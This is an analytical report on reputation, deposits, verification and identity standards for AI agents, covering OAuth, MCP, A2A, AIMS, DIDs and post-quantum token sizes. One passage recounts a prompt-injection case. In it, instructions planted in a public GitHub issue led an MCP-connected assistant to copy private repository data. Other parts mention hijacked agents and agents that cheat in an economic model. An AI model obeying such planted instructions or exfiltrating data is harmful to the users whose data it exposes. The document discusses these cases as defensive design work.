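Tomašev and colleagues expect a good reputation to be valuable enough that agents will behave well to protect it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a good reputation can instead lead an agent to misbehave. A better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also increases the amount it could steal.

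In their model, an honest agent earns a fee f on each euro of business it handles. A dishonest one can take a share θ of that euro once and start again under a new name. The agent values income in the next round at β times income today, so a fee that continues for ever is worth f / (1 − β). If reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation when:

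```
θ > f / (1 − β)
```

With their example values, the agent can steal 70 cents per euro and earns a fee of 6 cents. If β is 0.95, the future fees are worth 1.20 euros, and a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. If β is 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents, and a better reputation increases the temptation to steal. A sub-agent that exits after one order has no future fees, so β is effectively zero and the inequality always holds. Any deterrent must therefore act on a party that expects to stay in business.

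A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make the temptation to cheat fall as reputation grows. If β is 0.9 and locking up a euro costs 3 cents a round, a deposit of more than about 14 cents per euro of business is enough, by Gatta and colleagues' formula. But honest agents also bear the cost of locking up money, and in the model a larger deposit never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it. If locking up money is expensive enough, raising the deposit can increase the temptation for agents with a lot of business, though in the simplified case it doesn't create new situations in which cheating is profitable. These results come from theory and numerical solutions, with no data from real markets.

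### A deposit scheme that researchers have tested

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a deposit scheme and ran it on a public blockchain. They note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions, and that a customer may have to get the evidence for a claim from the company it is claiming against. Their scheme works as follows:

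1. The company that provides the agent publishes a rule that software can check, such as "never pay a seller outside this list". It locks a deposit in a smart contract.
2. Software around the agent logs each tool call. After every entry it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far.
3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and puts up a small bond.
4. The provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the log doesn't match the hashes, the user wins.
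5. If the verifier finds a violation, the contract pays the user from the deposit and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The researchers applied the rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks. The checks found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. When agents also recorded permissions and other relevant facts as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8%. Detection rates varied widely by benchmark. The checks caught more than 90% of successful prompt injections in AgentDojo, but only 16% to 19% of the violating runs in a customer-service benchmark, which rose to 58% to 63% with the structured data.

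The checks also reported a violation in about 7% of the clean runs, which could become expensive where violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, the improved version would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 730 clean runs. A user who learned which clean runs trigger the rule could file claims for those runs.

A provider that knows how to make its agent break a rule can also cheat by doing so in its own sessions and paying the deposit back to itself before real victims claim. Users might hijack an agent on purpose to collect compensation, but Hua and colleagues would still pay them, because an agent should obey its rules even under attack. The scheme covers only objective rules, so it could handle an order placed with an unlisted seller but not a poor choice of seals. It also assumes that the provider installs the logging software honestly, and it doesn't cover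 agents that delegate to agents without it. The distributor could claim only if the provider had registered it as the claimant for that session.

For a swarm, the size of the deposit matters as much as its rules. If each of Ana's 200 sub-agents needed a 400-euro deposit to cover its order, her company would have to lock up 80,000 euros for a 5,000-euro errand. A shared 5,000-euro deposit is more practical, but if all the sub-agents failed together, it would cover only twelve losses of 400 euros.

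Small firms may not be able to afford even that. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents own no assets and suggests that they stake their reputation instead, so that a default damages their score. This would admit more agents, but a reputation that can be faked for a few cents provides little security.

### Recording how somebody checked the work

An agent's record also depends on what counts as a success and how hard its tasks were. Suppose an agent that succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones takes 95 easy tasks and five hard ones. It will score about 97%. A specialist that takes only hard tasks and succeeds at 90% of them will score lower, even though it is a much better choice for a hard task. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents could inflate a simple score by accepting only easy, low-risk work.

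Their alternative is a collection of signed credentials, each covering a particular skill and issued by someone in a position to judge it. A buyer might ask for an agent that a trusted industry body has certified as able to translate legal documents. For Ana's errand, a pump manufacturer could certify that a configuration identifies replacement seals correctly. The distributor wouldn't have to interpret an overall score, but it would have to decide which issuers to believe.

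*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds a record of how each outcome was checked. Each entry contains the agent, task, method of checking, outcome, strength of the check, time and any later dispute. Automated tests count for more than a scan of the code, and review by an expert who tries to break the work counts for most. The system keeps a separate "card" for each kind of task and gives more weight to strong and recent evidence.

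*AgentReputation* gives the example of a security audit of software that holds $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security tasks checked only by scanners. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by experts. α would rank higher on a simple score, but the paper's method ignores the debugging and either selects β or requires a larger deposit from α.

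That is clearly the better choice, but the evidence for β is limited. With 30 audits, an 85% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Separate cards make this worse by dividing the few outcomes among several kinds of work. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the design. They also leave open how to measure the strength of a check and how to stop agents and checkers from colluding, though they suggest choosing checkers at random.

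Another problem is that a short-lived agent may be gone before the results of its work are known. A program can check within a second that sub-agent 137 ordered the right part number, but nobody will know for months whether the seals last. The record needs to include both the agent's configuration and its principal, so that a late result can be attributed to something that still exists.

### Starting without a record

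Every new sub-agent lacks a history, so a rule requiring one from each instance would exclude them all. If the record belongs to a configuration or a principal, this *cold start* problem arises only when the configuration changes or a new customer arrives. Chishti and colleagues suggest asking newcomers for larger deposits, giving them harmless tasks at first, or having them complete demonstration tasks, but do not settle the right balance.

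Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents more authority as trust in them grows. Agents that are trusted little would face mandatory oversight and low limits on the value of their transactions, while those with a strong reputation would work with almost no intervention. Routine permissions could stay in place, but access to systems such as a hospital's would last only for the task and might need a person's approval.

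The distributor could turn a pooled record into a spending limit by dividing the average loss it will tolerate on an order by the highest failure rate the record hasn't ruled out. If it tolerates 4 euros, the limits would be:

| Clean outcomes | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9 euros |
| 30 | 9.5% | 42 euros |
| 300 | 1% | about 400 euros |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 4,000 euros |

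Agents could climb such a ladder very quickly. Two hundred sub-agents can place 300 tiny orders in a minute, and a thief who pays for them can resell the seals. The distributor should therefore limit how fast authority can grow, count only orders of a similar size, and apply the limit to the principal's total. A principal with a good payment history could start a new configuration higher up the ladder, since the principal would pay if the software failed.

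Authority must also shrink quickly. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel an agent's tokens throughout a delegation chain if its reputation suddenly dropped. That would help against a hijacked agent but also let a competitor stop Ana's errand with a few false complaints, so cancellation should depend on evidence that somebody has checked. Their framework is an untested proposal. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) similarly gives agents higher budgets as they reach higher tiers. It suggests enforcing the ceilings with deposits of computing time, payments held back until someone has checked the work, or public audit histories, but leaves the detailed design for later.

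### Proving a record without revealing it

Ana's company may not want to show the distributor which suppliers it uses or how much it buys. The zero-knowledge proofs of past work that Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino suggested would avoid this. For a claim of at least 300 clean outcomes, such a proof could work like this:

1. Whoever keeps the record takes the true number v and computes a commitment, C = vG + rH. G and H are fixed public values and r is a secret random number. C hides v but prevents anyone from changing it later.
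2. The distributor subtracts 300G from C, which gives a commitment to v − 300.
3. The agent proves that this hidden number lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. If v were less than 300, the proof would fail.
4. The proof includes a one-time value from the distributor, so nobody can replay it.

In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built and measured a system that uses this kind of proof to show that a client's order is within a limit. On one ordinary cloud processor, creating a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0. The proof was 608 bytes. This is fast enough even for an agent that runs for 30 seconds. However, the tests covered limits on private values, not records of past conduct.

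The main weakness is that the proof covers only the number in the commitment, so an agent could commit to 500 invented outcomes and still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna proposes having the source of the data sign the commitment, or tying the proof to hardware evidence about which program read the value. The hardware version has been tried only with a mock attestation authority.

A proof that an agent had 300 clean outcomes also doesn't show how often it failed. Somebody other than the agent must count both successes and failures, and the agent must also prove that it had few failures. Public ledgers don't yet provide such a count. Almost none of the ERC-8004 ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected came with evidence of a payment or a task, so a proof based on them would only hide how weak the ratings are.

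Proving how an agent behaved takes longer than proving a number. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to prove that an agent's output closely matches the output of a repeat run, without revealing either output. It reports that this takes about 174 to 750 milliseconds, depending on the amount of output, compared with about 120 seconds for another system that proves the model's entire computation. Sub-agent 137 would have exited long before the slower proof was ready. The faster proof convinces only the auditor it was made for, so the agent couldn't present it to the next supplier as part of a record.

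## What existing identity systems would have to change

Ana's company and the distributor each already have a staff directory, a login system and API keys. Neither will replace all of these to handle an order of pump seals. Most of what agents need will have to come from changes to systems that companies already run.

### What organisations use now

Most companies fit an agent into a category they already have. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, describes four of these makeshift arrangements:

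- The agent works inside a user's session with that person's tokens, so every log shows the person.
- The agent gets a service account, which is an account for software, with a fixed secret. Such accounts typically have no named owner and no end date.
- The company treats the agent as an ordinary workload. This identifies the software but not the person it is acting for.
- The agent runs as a browser extension or plugin with broad permissions and no identity of its own, so administrators can't list it or cut off its access.

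Kalyanasundaram, of the software company WSO2, considers workload identity a natural foundation if it is combined with tokens that name both the agent and the user.

Borrowed human accounts are currently the bigger worry. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes the common practice of giving agents one's own credentials. Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, where the agent can impersonate them and reach everything they can. Sharing credentials is often the easiest way to get an agent working, and NIST expects it to continue until the secure method is just as easy. In March, a threat-modelling group at the OpenID Foundation told NIST that, more broadly, people and agents expect finer-grained results from identity systems than those systems can yet deliver.

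Nobody has measured well how common each arrangement is. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% use shared API keys. The same percentages appear in a 2026 report by Gravitee, which surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff. Gravitee sells API management software, including a remedy for the problem it reports. The two percentages can't be subtracted from 100 to find the share of organisations that lend agents human accounts, because Gravitee's 45.6% concerns how agents authenticate to one another.

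Another popular figure, 144 non-human identities for every human one, comes from an analysis of 27 million non-human identities by the security company Entro. The count includes service accounts and API keys, so it is good evidence that companies already run a lot of unattended software, but not that they run many agents.

In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

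### What fails in each system

Companies use several kinds of identity system together, and agents break a different assumption in each. SAML is a single sign-on standard that predates OpenID Connect.

| System | Assumption that fails | Proposed change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Somebody registers each application, and a person approves its access | Register the platform once, name each running copy, and tie tokens to keys | Cross-domain grants were awaiting publication in August; most agent extensions are individual drafts |
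| OpenID Connect | The login describes a person at a screen | Tokens that name both person and agent; approval by phone for exceptions | Phone approval (CIBA) is a finished standard; agent-specific tokens are drafts |
| Company directories | Each entry is a person who stays for years | Entries for agents, each with an accountable owner | SCIM, the standard for managing accounts, can hold the extra fields; a common format for agents is still a proposal |
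| SAML | A person with a browser starts a session | Keep it for staff and give agents OAuth tokens | In wide use for people, unsuitable for agents |
| Public certificate authorities | The applicant controls a domain name and needs a certificate for days or months | Leave agents to companies' own issuers | Maximum lifetime is 200 days, falling to 47 in March 2029 |
| MCP | Whoever hosts a tool will take care of authentication | Check the agent and the user's permission at every tool call | The specification follows draft OAuth 2.1; servers apply it unevenly |
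| A2A | Other protocols will establish an agent's authority | Signed agent cards, plus proof of authority at every handover | Signed cards exist; proof across several handovers has no common standard |

Public certificate authorities need almost no change. Even a 47-day certificate would last about 135,000 times as long as sub-agent 137. Google Chrome's rules are also phasing out public certificates that let a caller prove its identity, so agents soon couldn't log in with one anyway. Agents still depend on public certificates indirectly, because these protect the web addresses where platforms publish their keys.

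Otsuka and colleagues conclude that SAML "fails outright" for agents because it depends on a browser session. Ana can still use it to sign in each morning, and her company's authorization server can then issue the purchasing agent its own token.

### OAuth and services that have never met the agent

The OAuth row is the hardest because several assumptions fail at once, and every fix has to work at services that Ana's company doesn't control. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September, with more planned for October, to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold.

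The meeting on 14 September dealt with stolen tokens. OAuth already has a method, DPoP, in which an application sends a signed statement with each request to prove that it holds the right key. That statement covers the request's address but not its contents. The group discussed a proposal to use HTTP Message Signatures instead, which can cover both. Flanagan warns that discussion in the group doesn't make the proposal a standard.

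Registration is the other weak point. An early solution let each application register itself automatically, but it leaves every server with many abandoned entries. Lombardo prefers a newer approach, in which an application's identifier is a web address where the server reads the application's description. The distributor then needs no entry for Ana's purchasing software before the first order. But the description applies to the software, so all 200 sub-agents share it. Telling them apart requires another mechanism, such as a signed grant from the platform for each agent.

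Neither change gives the distributor a reason to accept an order from a company it has never heard of.

### Directories and the owner of a sub-agent

Kalyanasundaram requires every agent in a company directory to have a unique identity and an owner who is liable for it. An administrator registers the agent with its purpose, model version and owner, gives it credentials and narrow permissions, monitors it, periodically checks that it still needs its access, and finally retires it. Retirement should also remove the identities of any sub-agents.

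This works well for the purchasing agent, but doing the same for every sub-agent would overload the systems connected to the directory. Creating and deleting 200 entries takes 400 changes. If the directory passes each change to 20 connected applications, Ana's errand causes 8,000 updates in half a minute, many of which would arrive after the sub-agent they describe had exited.

A better rule would be to register whatever lasts long enough for a person to manage. The purchasing agent gets an entry that names Ana as its owner. Sub-agents get short-lived credentials that link to that entry, and the company keeps their identifiers in its logs. Kalyanasundaram's invariants still hold, since each sub-agent has a unique name and an owner, but the directory changes only twice.

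### MCP and A2A

MCP spread faster than its security rules developed. Kalyanasundaram recounts that many early servers left authentication to whoever hosted them, and that a revision in March 2025 let servers delegate it to established identity providers. Two months later, researchers showed that data could be stolen even when the user was logged in. They planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, and an AI assistant connected through MCP followed them and copied data out of the user's private repositories.

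Better authentication would not have prevented this, because the assistant was genuine and its access was valid. Kalyanasundaram proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools that checks the agent and the user's permission for each tool, and records every call. If the token had worked only for the public repository, the hijacked assistant would have had nothing private to copy. But someone has to decide in advance which repository the task needs, and most people connecting an assistant to GitHub will not bother to do that.

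MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server request more information from the user in the middle of a task. NIST points out that it could be used to request a password, which would lead the agent to impersonate its user again. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but a malicious server can ignore it.

In A2A, the distributor's sales agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. If the distributor signs the card, an impostor can't alter it or publish a convincing fake in the distributor's name. The signature doesn't prove that the agent has those skills, since the distributor wrote the list. Sub-agent 137's card, if it had one, would describe a quote collector but wouldn't show the distributor that Ana had authorised it to buy anything. Kalyanasundaram wants the user's consent to carry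 through every handover, but A2A leaves this to other protocols. Otsuka and colleagues also found gaps in how A2A treats token lifetimes, scopes and consent.

### AIMS and the case for assembling existing standards

People who agree on most of these faults disagree about how to repair them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that separate groups keep reinventing mechanisms that already exist, which wastes effort and produces systems that can't work together. Their framework, AIMS (for Agent Identity Management System), defines no new protocol. It would handle sub-agent 137 like this:

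1. The platform gives the sub-agent exactly one identifier.
2. Before issuing a credential, the platform examines the software, the machine and the configuration. The result can affect whether the sub-agent gets a credential, what the credential contains and how long it lasts.
3. The sub-agent receives a short-lived credential that ties its identifier to a key. The language model must never have access to it.
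4. The sub-agent uses the key to authenticate to the distributor.
5. OAuth determines what it may do, and the tokens preserve Ana's identity for the distributor's decision and its records.
6. Monitoring can change that permission while the sub-agent is still working.

Two further components, policy and compliance, set the rules and measure whether the system follows them.

The best argument for this approach is that its parts have already survived years of attacks and mistakes, which a new protocol would still have to go through. Lombardo calls the problem "an assembly gap" and says that every component is already a published standard, a mature draft or a specification in use somewhere. Most of the framework's contributors work for companies that sell or run such systems, including Amazon, Okta and Ping Identity, so they have a commercial interest in assembling existing parts, though that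 doesn't make them wrong.

The IETF's WIMSE group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and by September had replaced it with the group's own document. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal. In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that its security sections were still unwritten.

Lombardo concedes several gaps, including approval in the middle of a task. With CIBA, the agent has to recognize when to ask for approval, but often only the service can identify an operation as risky. In a new draft, the *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, the service starts the approval request. If sub-agent 137 tried to change the delivery address, the distributor would return a signed challenge. The sub-agent would pass it to an application that can reach Ana through an authorization server, and her approval would produce a token for that one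 change. This suits a short-lived agent better because the distributor doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement of risk.

Two parts of AIMS seem weaker than the rest. AIMS presents short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, but a hijacked agent can keep renewing them. It also requires one identifier per agent without settling whether 200 copies are one agent or 200. A company that counted them as one could follow the rule and still be unable to tell which copy ordered the seals.

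### Two proposals called AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a separate protocol for agents called AAuth. Each agent has an identity at a web address where services can find its public key, and it signs every request with the matching private key. Nobody has to register the agent with a service beforehand, and a thief can't use a copied token without the private key.

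The case for a new protocol with compulsory signing is strongest when Ana's agents deal with a supplier for the first time. Under OAuth, the developer has to combine separate extensions for registration, proof of possession and delegation, and hope that the supplier supports the same combination. If the protocol makes signing compulsory, a hurried developer can't choose a weaker mode. However, thousands of suppliers already run OAuth, and none would gain much by being the first to add something else.

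OAuth and Hardt's design are becoming more similar. OAuth can now take an application's description from a web address, and its working group is discussing the kind of signature Hardt's design uses. They still differ on whether protections should be optional. OAuth's maintainers let existing services ignore new protections, which keeps old systems running but leaves many of them insecure. Hardt's design gives up compatibility with those systems to avoid this.

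Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth has the same name but a different purpose. It extends OAuth for people who reach an agent by telephone or text message and so can't approve access in a browser. The agent collects identifying details in the conversation and exchanges them for a token with narrow permissions. The main danger is that a language model may invent or garble a detail and gain access to somebody else's account. The extension could help a customer who phones the distributor's agent about a late delivery, but it doesn't help sub-agent 137, which never talks to a person.

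### Identifiers without a central issuer

A decentralised identifier (DID) points to a small document containing its holder's public key. The holder creates the identifier and controls the matching private key. Ramil and colleagues argue that only identifiers agents can create and prove for themselves will be unique everywhere. They reason that centrally issued identifiers, such as email addresses, assume a registrar that everyone trusts and a stable account holder. Agents, however, copy themselves and disappear at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another.

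This criticism is fair for email addresses but weaker for workload identity, which has no central registrar either. Each company runs its own issuer and chooses which other issuers to accept. Ramil and colleagues regard SPIFFE as complementary to their design. Their design also lets people keep logging in through existing systems such as OAuth and ties the agent's new identifier to the person's old one, so holding a person accountable for an agent still depends on an ordinary login.

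The cost and speed of creating a decentralized identifier (DID) depend on its type. If the DID is an encoded public key, a sub-agent can create one immediately. If it has to be registered on a blockchain, the sub-agent must wait for the network. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so even in the best case a short-lived sub-agent could spend a large part of its life waiting for its DID to be registered.

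The idea is most useful between companies. Kalyanasundaram wants to extend OAuth and treats new mechanisms as a last resort, but turns to DIDs at that boundary because Ana's company and the distributor share no identity provider. The agent would carry a signed credential that the distributor could check. But the distributor would still need a reason to trust the signer, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost.

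### Whether an identity should include behaviour

Otsuka and colleagues reject extending human identity systems to cover agents. A person has one body, a continuous life and legal standing, whereas an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change after it is registered and before it acts. They conclude that agent identity needs a design "from first principles" and that engineering alone won't close the gaps.

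Their argument depends largely on defining identity as a continuing relationship between what somebody declares an agent to be and what others observe it doing. By that definition, a hijacked agent with a valid certificate is an identity failure. Kasselman and colleagues would say that the certificate correctly identified the agent, and that authorization and monitoring should have limited the damage.

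I find the narrower definition more useful. The distributor can check a certificate in a millisecond, but nobody can check in advance what a language model will do with a hostile web page, and a definition covering both would make the first check depend on the second. Otsuka and colleagues also rate WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready for use, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything must be rebuilt from scratch. But they are right that combining existing components cannot provide a way to check whether an order matches what Ana meant, and that no standard in use covers long delegation chains from end to end.

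Stripped of the argument about old and new, the camps differ on three practical points:

| Point of disagreement | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| How a service first accepts an agent | Somebody sets up trust in its issuer (AIMS) | The agent presents its own key, and the service decides what that is worth (Hardt, Ramil and colleagues) |
| Whether protection is optional | Add it to OAuth, and let old services continue without it | Make every agent sign every request (Hardt) |
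| What identity must establish | Which software is calling and for whom (AIMS) | Also whether it behaves as declared (Otsuka and colleagues, Ramil and colleagues) |

AIMS looks like the quickest route for orders between companies that already trade with each other, since both sides have most of the components. Hardt's approach is more useful on the open web. None of these proposals helps an unfamiliar agent get thirty days' credit until someone the distributor trusts backs it.

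### NIST's work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has sided with those who would combine existing standards. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards on agents, with OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP among the candidates. They suggested three uses for agents inside companies: helping staff with everyday work, analysing security data, and writing and releasing software. The project would eventually produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

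The paper was open for comment until 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk in November (Galluzzo, 2026).

The August post, by Fisher and Galluzzo, drew on those responses. It lists five bad habits: sharing credentials, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and asking people to approve too much. It argues that agents make these old mistakes more damaging, and that companies can already replace a permanent API key with a short-lived token for one service. It also says that people who start short-lived agents often forget to make the credentials short-lived too, a point many companies seem to have missed.

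In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. Fisher and Galluzzo had announced it as a guide to the principles behind durable designs.

Starting inside companies makes sense, because a company whose agents all still share one API key can't use anything more elaborate. But it postpones the case that existing standards handle worst, which is agents using public-facing services. NIST acknowledges that these services have little or no control over an agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to a user.

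### Post-quantum signatures and long delegation chains

Every system in the table relies on digital signatures and will have to change algorithms. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement of 5 December made this more urgent. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether today's agent tokens are signed with one of them.

NIST's main replacement is ML-DSA, which it published as the standard FIPS 204 in 2024. In the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, a public key takes 1,312 bytes and a signature 2,420. Ed25519, the algorithm in Biscuit and AIP tokens, needs 32 and 64. A delegation chain that carries one key and one signature per link grows accordingly:

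| Algorithm | One link | Five links | Five links as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 96 bytes | 480 bytes | 640 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3,732 bytes | 18,660 bytes | 24,880 bytes |

The last column matters because tokens usually travel in a header, and headers carry text. The usual encoding, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters. By default, the web servers Apache and nginx accept about 8,000 bytes in one header line, and Node.js accepts about 16,000 for all the headers together. A five-link chain with ML-DSA-44 exceeds both limits even without any restrictions, and only one link fits within Apache's. Falcon, a more compact algorithm that NIST has also selected, would need about 10,400 characters for five links, which still exceeds Apache's limit.

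Certificates escape this problem because they travel in the handshake that opens a connection. For tokens, there are several ways around it:

- Suppliers could raise their limits. But one supplier that forgets, or one gateway along the way, is enough to block the request.
- The agent could put the chain in the body of the request. Many gateways decide whether to admit a request from its headers alone, so they would need new software.
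- The agent could send the chain once and refer to it by a hash afterwards. This suits a sub-agent that makes 20 calls to one supplier, though the supplier has to remember the chain.
- An authorization server could check the chain and replace it with a single token. One ML-DSA-44 signature takes about 3,200 characters, which fits easily, but each agent then has to contact the server.

Switching to post-quantum signatures would barely affect macaroons. They use keyed hashes, which quantum computers threaten far less than public-key signatures, and they carry only the latest signature, however long the delegation chain is. They would still have the drawback that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it.

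Companies could also use different signature algorithms for different links in the chain. A forged signature is useful only while services still accept it, whereas an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later. The key that signs Ana's grant therefore needs post-quantum protection sooner than a key that expires after 30 seconds. With ML-DSA-44 on the first link and Ed25519 on the other four, the chain is short enough to fit, at about 5,500 characters.

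In the mixed chain, as in any Biscuit, the key that authorises the second link stays useful until the grant expires, which for Ana is Friday. An attacker who could break Ed25519 by then could discard every restriction below her grant and spend the full 5,000 euros, though not forge a larger grant. Protecting the second link with ML-DSA-44 as well would prevent this, but the chain would again exceed Apache's limit.
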